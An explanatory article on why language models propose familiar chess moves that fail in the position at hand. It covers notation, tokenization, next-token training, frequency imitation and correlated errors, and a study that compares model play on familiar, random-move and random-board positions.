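# Why language models suggest familiar chess moves that do not fit the position

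## Chess notation, chess engines and next-token prediction

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of its training text is about chess, and people ask it for moves as they would ask a coach. It usually answers immediately, with a confident explanation, and in well-known positions it is often right. In other positions, it suggests a move that thousands of players have made in similar-looking games, but that fails because of a specific detail of the current position.

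In an invented example, a user playing Black types the moves 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 g6 4. Qf3 and asks for the best reply. The model suggests Bg7, explaining that the move develops the bishop to an active square, guards the weak pawn on f7 and clears the way for castling. Bg7 is the usual follow-up to moving the g-pawn, and the explanation sounds like standard textbook advice. But a bishop on g7 does not guard f7. White's queen takes the pawn there, protected by the bishop on c4, and Black is checkmated. The trap is old and a strong model may well avoid it, but anyone with a board can check the example.

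### Two ways of writing a position

Unless the user supplies a picture, the model gets no board, only text, usually in one of two standard formats. Portable Game Notation (PGN) records a game as a list of moves. rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994) set it out as a format that people can read and programs can parse. A full record begins with labelled lines for the event, the players and the result. Then come the moves:

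```
1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 g6 4. Qf3
```

The letter in a square's name gives the column, or file, from a on White's left to h. The number gives the row, or rank, counted from White's side. A capital letter in front names the piece (N is the knight, since K is the king), and a pawn move has none. In PGN, "Qf3" means the queen moves to f3, but it does not show where the queen came from. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) therefore used UCI notation, which gives both squares, here h5f3. To work out from PGN that h5 is now empty, a model has to go back to move 2 and follow the queen forward, then do the same for every other piece. *ChessArena* (2025) gave its models UCI instead of PGN for this reason.

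That format, Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), describes a single position. The same position looks like this:

```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1p1p/2n3p1/4p3/2B1P3/5Q2/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR b KQkq - 1 4
```

The first field lists the eight ranks from Black's side to White's, separated by slashes. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and a digit counts consecutive empty squares. The remaining five fields give the side to move (b for Black), the castling rights, any square where an en passant capture is possible (none here), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that a FEN line omits the game's history. A reader can still find every piece without replaying the game.

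FEN records where the pieces stand, but the reader must work out what they attack. White's queen is in the row "5Q2", and the pawn it attacks is four ranks away in the row "pppp1p1p". Five empty squares come before the queen, so it is on the sixth file. Four pawns and an empty square come before the target pawn, so it is on the sixth file too. The reader must also check that the sixth square is empty in each of the three rows between them, which it is. Finding the bishop's attack on f7 requires similar counting along a diagonal, where the file shifts by one with every rank.

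### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before chess notation reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary that the model processes as units. General tokenizers are built for ordinary writing, and their cuts do not follow the squares of a board. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) shows how the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, splits a FEN line. The row "R4RK1", with the slash before it, becomes "/R", "4", "RK" and "1", so one token covers a rook and a king and another covers four empty squares. Tokenizers split move lists in a similar way. For example, "4. Qf3" might become "4", ".", " Q", "f" and "3", though the exact cuts vary by tokenizer.

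It is uncertain how much uneven tokenization matters. Dionisopoulos and colleagues worried that it would hinder spatial understanding, but the three board formats they tried gave similar scores on the untrained base model. Researchers who build chess models mostly remove the problem anyway. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) wrote every empty square as a dot, so that a board always takes 64 characters. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) gave each square its own token, so "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3" becomes six tokens. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) added tokens for the 64 squares and 12 piece types to a general model because its tokenizer handled square names inconsistently.

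Next-token prediction is the training task. The model takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, training minimises the sum

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the training text, where xₜ is the token at place t. No term in that sum refers to a chessboard. If a game record continues with Nf6, training makes Nf6 likelier after that text; if the player blundered with Bg7, it makes Bg7 likelier. A move that the model favours because it often followed similar-looking text is a habit, and a habit can be excellent advice whenever the similar text came from similar positions. Developers train their models further after this stage, on instructions and on rewards for good answers, but the output still appears one token at a time,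 explanation included.

A chess move may span several tokens, so its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose that after "4. Qf3" the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "B" as the start of Black's reply, and 0.80 to "g7" after "B". The probability of Bg7 is then 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them. Parfenova (2026) did this in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* to rank candidate moves in endgame puzzles.

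General language models have almost certainly been trained on chess game records, opening manuals, annotated games and forum arguments. *ChessQA* (2025) infers that models must have been trained on chess notations because these are so common in online databases, engines and forums. This remains an inference, since the exact training data of commercial models is not public. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, call the training data opaque and estimate its contents from how often a position occurs in a database of master games. Although chess text is plentiful, Dionisopoulos and colleagues think models play badly partly because developers seldom emphasise chess data in the first stage of training.

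### What an engine does instead

A chess engine works from the position itself, generating the legal moves, following the continuations after each, and scoring the resulting positions. It then picks the move with the best outcome against the opponent's best replies. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) traces this division into search and evaluation to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, scored positions with handwritten rules. Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, now scores them with a neural network but still uses search.

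In the opening example, Black has 32 legal moves and material is level. We can compare two of those moves, Bg7 and Nf6, by hand, scoring the resulting positions by material alone: 100 points for a pawn, 300 for a knight or bishop, and 900 for a queen.

| Black's move | White's reply and what follows | Score for Black |
|---|---|---|
| Bg7 | Queen takes f7 | Checkmate, game lost |
| Nf6 | Queen takes f6, Black's queen recaptures | +600 |
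| Nf6 | Bishop takes f7, Black's king recaptures | +200 |
| Nf6 | A quiet move such as d3 | 0 |

White will choose the reply that is worst for Black, so Bg7 counts as a loss, while Nf6, which blocks the queen's path down the f-file, is worth 0. The engine therefore plays Nf6. Once it has found the mate after Bg7, it can skip White's other replies to that move, which is called pruning. If the engine had stopped counting right after White's queen took on f6, Black would have appeared to be a knight down and Nf6 would have looked like a mistake, so engines keep following captures until the exchange is over.

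A search tree that Dionisopoulos and colleagues generated with Stockfish shows the same reversal. Of three candidate moves, a knight capture had the highest initial valuation, +787, but fell to −464 once the search took the replies into account. Stockfish selected a rook move that ended at +4. Taking replies into account means searching many positions. In the opening example, one move by each side already leads to more than a thousand.

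### Centipawn loss and Elo

Engines report their scores in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. Centipawn loss is how much a move worsens the engine's score for the player who makes it. Pleiss and colleagues define it as

loss = min(max(0, score before − score after), 1,000)

with both scores from the mover's side. The engine's best move has a loss of 0, and the cap keeps one disaster from swamping an average. One of their positions comes from the Ruy López, a very common opening, with Black to move. Stockfish's best move leaves White 28 centipawns ahead, so the position is worth −28 to Black. The popular reply a6 leaves Black at −41, and −28 − (−41) gives a loss of 13. The reply Nd4, which GPT-5 proposed at its minimal reasoning setting, costs 43. As a rough guide, Pleiss and colleagues treat anything under 10 as equal to the best move, 10 to 50 as a minor inaccuracy, 50 to 100 as a noticeable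 mistake, and figures far above 100 as blunders.

The same loss in centipawns can matter more in a level position than when a player is far ahead. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) converts centipawns into an estimated chance of winning, using a formula from the chess site Lichess. By that formula, losing 100 centipawns lowers a player's chance from 50% to about 41% in a level position, but by only about one percentage point when the player is 1,000 centipawns ahead.

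An Elo rating measures results, not moves. It comes from games against rated opponents, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's lead in points. A lead of 200 predicts about 76% of the available points and a lead of 400 about 91%. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, against 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. Taken at face value, the gap between Gemini and the grandmaster predicts four or five points for the model in a hundred games. Ratings only compare players within one pool, so Stockfish's 3652, which comes from a list of engines playing each other, does not belong on the same scale. A rating is also an average over whole games, and two players with the same number can make their mistakes in quite different positions.

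### Three kinds of failure

"The model got it wrong" can mean three things, and much of the evidence on the subject is hard to interpret without distinguishing them.

The first is an illegal move, one the rules forbid in the given position. Pleiss and colleagues include a position in which White's king is in check, so White's next move must end the check. GPT-3.5 proposed promoting a pawn, and GPT-5 at minimal reasoning proposed a knight capture. Both moves are illegal because they leave the king in check.

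Some moves are legal but damage the player's position. In another example from Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-3.5 advanced a pawn to e4, which lost a piece and worsened its position by 713 centipawns. Bg7 in the opening illustration is also a legal but bad move. Average centipawn loss can hide the difference between illegal moves and bad legal ones, because Pleiss and colleagues score an illegal move at 1,000, the same as a move that allows checkmate. They therefore report the rate of illegal moves separately.

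Finally, a good move can come with a false explanation. Dionisopoulos and colleagues show an answer by Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, that recommends developing a knight to c6 partly because this supports pushing a pawn from d7 to d5, although there is no pawn on d7. The researchers had kept only answers whose moves passed a quality threshold, so this one went into their training data along with its false reasoning.

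Hebbar and colleagues measured false explanations on a larger scale. They gave models a FEN line and a move already played, and asked them to explain the move as a coach would. A language model with access to chess software then checked the individual statements. Most of the moves were sound, and the models had not chosen them, so the errors could not have come from bad choices of move. Without access to chess tools, GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of the checkable statements wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 20.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.8%. One explanation falsely described a queen on e4 as attacking a bishop on b4. Human players agreed with at least 83% of the errors the checking model flagged and found others it had missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

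## Theory: what a model learns from predicting recorded moves

Suppose 1,000 training games reach the same position, and the players choose a knight move in 700 of them, a bishop move in 200 and a pawn move in 100. Next-token training pushes the model towards probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for these moves, even if an engine would choose the bishop move.

### Why the model copies frequencies

To keep the mathematics short, treat each move as a single token. Grouping the training sum by context, meaning the text before the move, gives the average loss:

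loss = −Σ_c (N_c / N) Σ_m p(m | c) log q(m | c)

Here N_c is the number of times context c occurs among the N training examples, p(m | c) is the share of those cases in which players chose move m, and q(m | c) is the probability the model assigns to that move. The expression is the cross-entropy between what players did and what the model predicted.

Each context has its own inner sum, so the model can minimise each sum separately. Within a context, the probabilities q must add up to 1, and under that constraint the sum is smallest when the ratio p/q is the same for every move. The shares p also add up to 1, so the ratio must be 1. The best prediction is therefore q = p, the recorded frequencies. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proves this for systems that recommend the next product or video to a user. Those systems train on the same loss, so the result also applies to chess moves.

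In the example above, the loss strongly favours imitation. With natural logarithms, a model that predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.80. Raising the popular knight move to 0.9 and splitting the rest evenly increases the loss to 0.97. A model that instead puts 0.9 on the bishop move, because it is the best move on the board, has a loss of 2.42. Further training cannot bring the loss below 0.80, which is the entropy of the players' choices. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) explains that entropy is a floor for any next-token model.

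Chess programs built to imitate people confirm that predicting the played move and finding the best move are separate tasks. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a set of neural networks that each learned from players in one rating band between 1100 and 1900. Every network predicted best near the band it had trained on, and less well the further it moved away. The worst pairing, a network trained on 1900-rated players and tested on 1100-rated ones, still matched 46% of moves. No version of Stockfish or of Leela, an engine built around a neural network, did better than that at any level of human play. Nobody should expect a score near 100% either, since, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out, even the same player does not always make the same move in the same position. (If an engine supplies the moves for training, the same mathematics makes the model imitate the engine,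 and a later section takes up models of that kind.)

The proof by Han and colleagues assumes that contexts are sorted into a finite number of states and that the model can assign any probabilities within each state. This matters in chess because the model gives the same prediction for any two positions in the same state, and that prediction matches how often each move was played across all the positions in that state.

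### Two positions that differ in six characters

After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4, the Italian Game, Black's move 3...Nf6 is a main line. It develops a knight and attacks the pawn on e4. Now replace White's second move with Qh5. After 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4, the same 3...Nf6 looks even more attractive, because it attacks the queen. But it allows 4. Qxf7, which is checkmate. Black has a good reply in 3...g6, which also attacks the queen and blocks her path to f7. (If she then retreats to f3, the result is the position in the invented example that opened the previous section.)

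In the move lists, the only difference is "Nf3" against "Qh5". In FEN, each line has 65 characters, and carets mark the six in each that differ:

```
Italian position
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/2B1P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3
                        ^       ^^^             ^ ^

Early-queen position
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR b KQkq - 3 3
                        ^^       ^             ^ ^^
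```

Black's legal moves are almost the same too. Of the 31 in the Italian position, 28 are also legal in the early-queen position. The exceptions are f6 and f5, because the queen pins the f-pawn to the king, and h5, because the queen occupies that square. A model could therefore predict legal replies quite well without tracking where the queen is.

There is some evidence that networks take this kind of shortcut. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on records of Othello, a board game with simpler rules, and then retrained some of them to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. In a broader test, the networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. This test measured how networks adapt to new tasks,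 so it does not prove that they lacked other information about the board. The result fits the theory because distinctions between boards reduce this loss only when they help the network predict the next token.

The early-queen trap is a poor test of a language model because beginners' books and websites explain it so often, usually under the name Scholar's Mate. Language models struggle with exceptions that no text describes. In an ordinary middlegame, a standard move can become a blunder because a rook stands one square further to the left, and usually nobody has written about that position.

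### What happens when the model merges them

Suppose a model cannot tell two such positions apart. In this invented example, 90% of the cases are the common position, where players nearly always choose Nf6, and the other 10% are the rare one, where they nearly always choose g6.

| | Share of cases | Nf6 | g6 | Other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common position | 90% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Rare position | 10% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
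| Merged prediction | 100% | 72.5% | 13.5% | 14% |

A model that merges the two positions gives Nf6 a probability of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5% and g6 a probability of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%. If it always picks the most likely move, it plays Nf6 in both positions and matches 72.5% of the recorded moves. A model that separates the positions plays Nf6 in the common one and g6 in the rare one, and matches 81%. The two models differ by only 8.5 points on a benchmark, but in the rare position the first model matches 5% of the recorded moves instead of 90% and plays the losing move every time.

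Comparing the model's probabilities with the moves players chose would not reveal the problem, because the merged model gives Nf6 a probability of 72.5% and players chose it in exactly 72.5% of all the cases. A model whose probabilities match the observed frequencies is called calibrated. Calibration is an average over all cases that receive the same probability, so it can hide differences between them. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated test assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it, but the group might consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which a predictor that assigns everyone the overall average is perfectly calibrated but can be useless for individuals.

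Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decomposition that splits the expected loss into parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The grouping loss is the loss that comes from giving the same prediction to cases with different true probabilities. With "other moves" counted as a single option, the merged chess model has a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.19 and an irreducible loss of 0.59, for a total of 0.78. Checking only calibration would miss the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the grouping loss of existing networks for images and text and found it in both, notably on data that differed from the training data.

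Training favors separating the positions, since doing so would remove the 0.19, but this pressure weakens as the exception becomes rarer. If the rare position makes up one case in a thousand instead of one in ten, separating it lowers the average loss by only 0.0024. Han and colleagues argue that developers typically stop training when the average loss no longer improves much, so errors on rare items can remain in the finished model. Their analysis concerns a simplified model early in training, and a large network trained on enough data may still learn many rare exceptions. Still, it suggests looking for mistakes in exceptions that are rare, resemble something common, and come with no written warning.

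### Why the popular move is often good

A model trained on mediocre games can play better than mediocre chess. One reason is that players are trying to win. Nf6 became a main line in the Italian Game because it has held up in centuries of play, and a model that repeats it benefits from that experience without calculating anything itself.

The other reason is statistical. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on games from Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models saw only PGN text, with no board, rules or player ratings. The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish at three weak settings and calculated its rating on Lichess's scale.

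The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how the program chooses a move from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program draws at random, so a move with a probability of 70% is played 70% of the time. At temperatures near 0, it nearly always plays the most likely move. With this setting, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, well above the rating of any player they had learned from.

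According to a proof in the same paper, a model sampling at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best player it learned from. The model's distribution is the average of the players' distributions, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. The proof assumes that all the players face the same positions equally often. Always playing the most likely move can avoid this limit because it works like a vote. If one player blunders with a rook and another with a pawn, each blunder gets a low probability, and the model plays the sensible move that most of them would have found.

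The improvement per move was modest. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, playing the most likely move instead of drawing one at random raised Stockfish's average estimate of the chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where a random choice would sometimes have been a serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown only that errors were removed, and that they have no evidence of the model finding ideas beyond those of human experts.

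In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a setting where they could control every error. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each got 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% correctly. Each wrong belief was drawn independently, so the errors were spread over many answers, while the experts who were right all gave the same one. Sampling at temperature 1 reduced the model's accuracy to roughly that of a single expert.

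### Mistakes that players share

Voting removes errors only if the voters make different ones. For example, suppose that in the early-queen position 40% of a group of beginners find g6 and the other 60% overlook the mate. The table compares two hypothetical ways those 60% might choose their moves.

| Black's reply | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| g6 (stops the mate) | 40% | 40% |
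| Nf6 | 12% | 60% |
| Bc5, d6, a6 and h6 | 12% each | 0% |
| Model's favourite | g6 | Nf6 |

Nf6, Bc5, d6, a6 and h6 all allow the same checkmate, and in both columns a beginner picked at random is right 40% of the time. A model that plays the most common move is always right if the beginners' mistakes are scattered, but always wrong if they share one mistake. The shared mistake is probably more realistic here, because Nf6 develops a piece and attacks the queen, which is what beginners have learned to look for. Chess advice spreads as rules like "develop with a threat" and "castle early", so players who go wrong by following a rule will tend to make the same mistake.

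The same holds for voting in general. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that errors tend to cancel if they are uncorrelated and every voter beats chance. If errors are correlated, the majority can be wrong more often than the average voter, but at most twice as often. In the table, the shared mistake raises the error rate from 60% to 100%.

Collecting more games does not repair this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves, for votes that are simply right or wrong, that a growing committee still fails in every situation where a typical member is more likely wrong than right. It also derives how many independent votes a correlated committee is worth, measured by how much its vote share varies:

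n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where n is the number of voters and γ the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones, and a million voters are still worth about ten.

Language models often make the same mistakes as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. These figures come from models voting on legal questions and do not carry over to chess players, but they show how much shared errors can lower the accuracy of a majority vote.

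The chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues hints at the same limit. Their model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outplay those players. They suspected that its training games were less varied, so they measured how widely players' choices spread in positions that occurred often. The spread was largest in the games capped at 1000 and smallest in those capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. That gap would instead come from mistakes that most 1500-rated players share. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the comparison covers only three rating caps and the measure leaves out most of the middlegame.

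A model can avoid learning a shared misconception if the people who know better supply more of the data. Abreu and colleagues treat this as a separate mechanism because non-experts often hold the same wrong belief. In their simulations, experts wrote more about the facts they were likely to get right. With enough experts who stuck closely to what they knew, the model reached high accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Something similar presumably happens in chess, since people who regularly play a sharp opening know its traps and account for many of its recorded games.

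*Mixture of Masters* (2026) provides some support from chess itself. It started from a network trained on chess games and tuned separate copies on the games of individual grandmasters. A combination of the strongest copies played better than an equally large combination of networks trained on randomly mixed games. So it helped to keep one player's choices together instead of averaging them with everyone else's. But regular players of an opening can contribute their knowledge only in positions they have reached, and most positions in a chess game have never occurred before.

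### How quickly recorded positions run out

White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 ways to play the first move. After that the count explodes:

| Moves by each side | Possible move sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 197,281 |
| 3 | 119,060,324 |
| 4 | 84,998,978,956 |

The database used in *Transcendence* holds about one billion games. After four moves by each side, there are about 85 possible move sequences for every game in it.

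This comparison exaggerates the problem, because most legal sequences are nonsense that nobody plays, and different orders of moves can lead to the same position. But even if each side had only three reasonable moves at every turn, ten moves by each side would give 3²⁰ sequences, about 3.5 billion, which is still more than the number of games. After 16 moves each, there would be 3³², nearly two million billion. When Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure how varied the players' choices were, they found that most positions between move 16 and the endgame occurred only once in their data.

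*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports that ten million Lichess games yielded about 530 million different positions. When the researchers took another thousand games from the following month, only 14.7% of the positions were already in that collection, most of them from very early in the game. The collection also contained only 1.33% of the starting positions from 10,000 chess puzzles, in which one particular sequence of moves works. Recording more games will still leave out most possible positions, because there are roughly 10⁴³ of them, according to an estimate by Shannon that Pleiss and colleagues cite.

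If a position occurs once in the training data, the recorded frequencies are 100% for the move played and 0% for every other move. If it never occurs, there are no frequencies to copy. In both cases, there is also no vote among players. The theory in *Transcendence* assumes that every player contributes moves in every position, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge becomes extremely unlikely after about move 15. From then on, a model can only draw on positions that it treats as similar. Merging positions in this way caused the blunder in the worked example, but it is also the only way the model can suggest a sensible move in a new position.

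The quality of the suggestion then depends on which similarities the model has learned to use. If it groups positions by pawn structure and castled kings, it will suggest the usual plans and overlook the misplaced rook. But training may also teach it more general rules. Abreu and colleagues describe how a model could combine facts from different sources to answer questions that none of those sources could answer. They expect this when a reusable rule is simpler than a long list of memorised cases and the model has a bias towards simple solutions. Chess has many such rules. A knight moves the same way in a famous opening as in a position nobody has seen, and a queen on h5 attacks an enemy piece on f7 whenever g6 is empty. The loss function doesn't prevent a network from learning these rules and using them everywhere, but Pleiss and colleagues found that models play worse as positions become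 less familiar.

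## Controlled tests on familiar and unfamiliar positions

To measure how much familiarity matters, Pleiss and colleagues gave five language models the same 1,500 chess positions: 500 that strong players have reached many times, 500 that came from random play, and 500 with pieces scattered over the board. A model that works out its moves from the position itself should do about equally well on all three sets, unless some are harder.

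### The 1,500 positions

The familiar positions come from a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million games by players rated 2200 or higher. The researchers searched outwards from the starting position and kept each position that at least 1,000 of those games had reached, stopping when they had 500 positions. If a position had appeared in fewer games, they dropped it and everything that followed from it. Because the search covered the earliest moves first, the positions they kept still have nearly every piece on the board.

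For the random-move positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game, and the researchers discarded any resulting position that appeared in the database. They chose ten moves because, in 50 simulated games where both sides picked from Stockfish's three best moves, positions new to the database started to appear after move nine. The random-move positions still look something like openings.

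A program made each random board by placing both kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random empty squares. It followed a few limits, such as allowing at most one queen per side and never putting the player who is not to move in check. Most of these boards would never come up in a game between two people who are trying to win.

Each model received a FEN line and a request for the best move. It had to give the move first, in two notations, and then explain it in at most three sentences. A model writes its answer in order, so unless it reasons beforehand, it settles on the move before it writes the explanation. Pleiss and colleagues ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting and also ran GPT-5 at a moderate one. They scored the moves with Stockfish and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns.

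### Results

Each cell gives the average centipawn loss, followed by the share of illegal moves.

| Model | Familiar positions | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648.2 / 62.8% | 893.4 / 82.4% | 989.5 / 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 174.5 / 14.4% | 514.2 / 28.0% | 849.4 / 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 55.5 / 3.0% | 440.8 / 21.0% | 838.0 / 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 / 2.2% | 434.1 / 17.0% | 829.7 / 72.0% |
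| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 / 0.2% | 207.2 / 8.2% | 728.6 / 51.6% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9.3 / 0.0% | 69.5 / 0.0% | 286.8 / 12.4% |

Small differences between the GPT rows and the Claude and Gemini rows mean little. The GPT figures use the move each model gave in UCI notation and a shallower Stockfish search, while the others use the move in standard notation and a deeper search.

Every model's average loss rose from left to right. Illegal moves also became more common, but GPT-5 with moderate reasoning played none in either familiar or random-move positions. Gemini played almost without error in known openings but played illegal moves on half of the random boards.

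Pleiss and colleagues also tested a program that picks legal moves at random and Leela, which learned by playing against itself, without any human games. In familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves at minimal reasoning lost about 26 centipawns on average. This was roughly a quarter of the random program's loss, which implies that a random move there loses around 105. On random boards, none of the GPT models at their lowest reasoning setting beat the random program, even when the researchers excluded illegal moves from the average. With two seconds per position, Leela lost between 3.9 and 53.7 centipawns, depending on the kind of position, and played no illegal moves.

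The penalty for illegal moves makes up much of the averages. On random boards, Gemini's 51.6% illegal moves account for 516 of its 728.6 centipawns. Subtracting the penalties leaves the average loss of the legal moves:

| Legal moves only | Familiar positions | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 136 | 439 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 318 | 392 |

In familiar positions, the two models' legal moves were equally good. Claude's average was higher only because it played 11 illegal moves in 500 positions and Gemini played one. On random boards Claude's figure is lower, but it gave a legal move on far fewer of them, and those may have been the easier ones, so the figure does not show that it played better. Both rows still rise steeply, so illegal moves explain only part of the decline.

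Pleiss and colleagues also argue that progress is slowing on unfamiliar positions. On their main scoring, the average loss fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o by 71% in familiar positions, 35% in random-move positions and 9% on random boards. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, it fell by 70%, 11% and 6%. But three models are a short series, and the comparison leaves out the main change in GPT-5, its ability to reason before it answers. In the table above, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning has a loss of 287 on random boards, 66% lower than GPT-4o's 849.

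### What longer reasoning changed

GPT-5 was the only model that Pleiss and colleagues tested at two levels of reasoning effort. The next table uses their main scoring, so its figures differ slightly from those above. The losses at minimal reasoning are calculated from the percentages they report.

| GPT-5 | Familiar positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with minimal reasoning | 51.5 | 846.2 |
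| Loss with moderate reasoning | 11.7 | 298.8 |
| Centipawns saved | 39.8 | 547.4 |
| Share of the loss removed | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| Tokens per position, moderate reasoning | 3,426 | 16,953 |
| Share removed per 1,000 tokens | 22.5% | 3.8% |
| Centipawns saved per 1,000 tokens | 11.6 | 32.3 |

Pleiss and colleagues focus on the share of the loss removed per 1,000 tokens, which was almost six times higher in familiar positions. They also note that the ratio of the loss on random boards to the loss in familiar positions rose from about 16 to about 25. They conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model make better use of what it has memorised and does little to help it solve new problems.

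The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. Measured in centipawns, reasoning reduced the loss nearly 14 times as much on random boards as on familiar positions, and nearly three times as much per token. Percentages are also useful, since a model that loses only 51 centipawns to begin with cannot reduce that loss by 547. But the percentage per 1,000 tokens was bound to be lower on random boards, because no model can remove more than 100% of its loss, and GPT-5, which controlled the length of its own output, wrote five times as much there. At 16,953 tokens per position, even perfect play on every random board would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, about a quarter of the figure for familiar positions.

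The measure is also an average over all the tokens, so it does not show whether the last thousand tokens helped less than the first thousand. One would need that comparison to conclude that reasoning becomes less useful as it continues.

Other results suggest that reasoning does more than improve recall. Reasoning removed the largest share, 85.3%, in random-move positions, which the database does not contain. On random boards, GPT-5's illegal moves fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. No recorded game could have supplied those moves, so the model must have computed more of the board position than it did before.

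The percentages do support a narrower claim, that reasoning left a larger part of the problem unsolved on random boards. A loss of 299 centipawns per move is about the value of a knight or bishop, too much to win games against a competent opponent. In one of the random positions, mentioned earlier, White is in check, and GPT-5 ignored the check at minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, it answered the check with a legal knight capture. But the capture gave up a winning position, losing 992 centipawns, because it let Black stop a pawn that was about to become a queen. The random program chose the same move.

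Leela had no human games to memorise, yet its loss was about 14 times higher in its worst group than in its best. GPT-5's ratios of 16 and 25 between the two kinds of position are therefore at least partly due to the positions themselves.

### Unfamiliar or just harder

A random board is new to the model, but it is also a different kind of chess problem. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore cannot isolate the effect of familiarity. They could not change what the models had trained on, and positions that differ from all recorded games also tend to differ in structure.

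| Average per position | Familiar positions | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves available | 26.3 | 31.2 | 19.8 |
| White's material, in pawns | 39.0 | 37.8 | 24.4 |
| Player to move is in check | 0.4% | 3.4% | 54.0% |

In known openings, most sensible moves do little harm. After random play, pieces often stand undefended, and a single oversight can lose one. To allow for this, the researchers excluded illegal moves and divided each model's loss by the loss of a random legal move in the same group. The decline remained for every language model. This adjusts for how much a careless move loses but not for how hard the good move is to find, which could differ between two groups even if careless moves lose the same amount in both.

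Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves. Anyone may take longer to find a good move in an unfamiliar position, but the rules are the same in every position. To check whether a move is legal, a player asks whether the piece can move that way, whether its path is clear and whether the player's own king would be under attack afterwards. These steps need no judgement or experience with similar positions. Someone who has learned them may be slower in an unfamiliar position but should not start making illegal moves.

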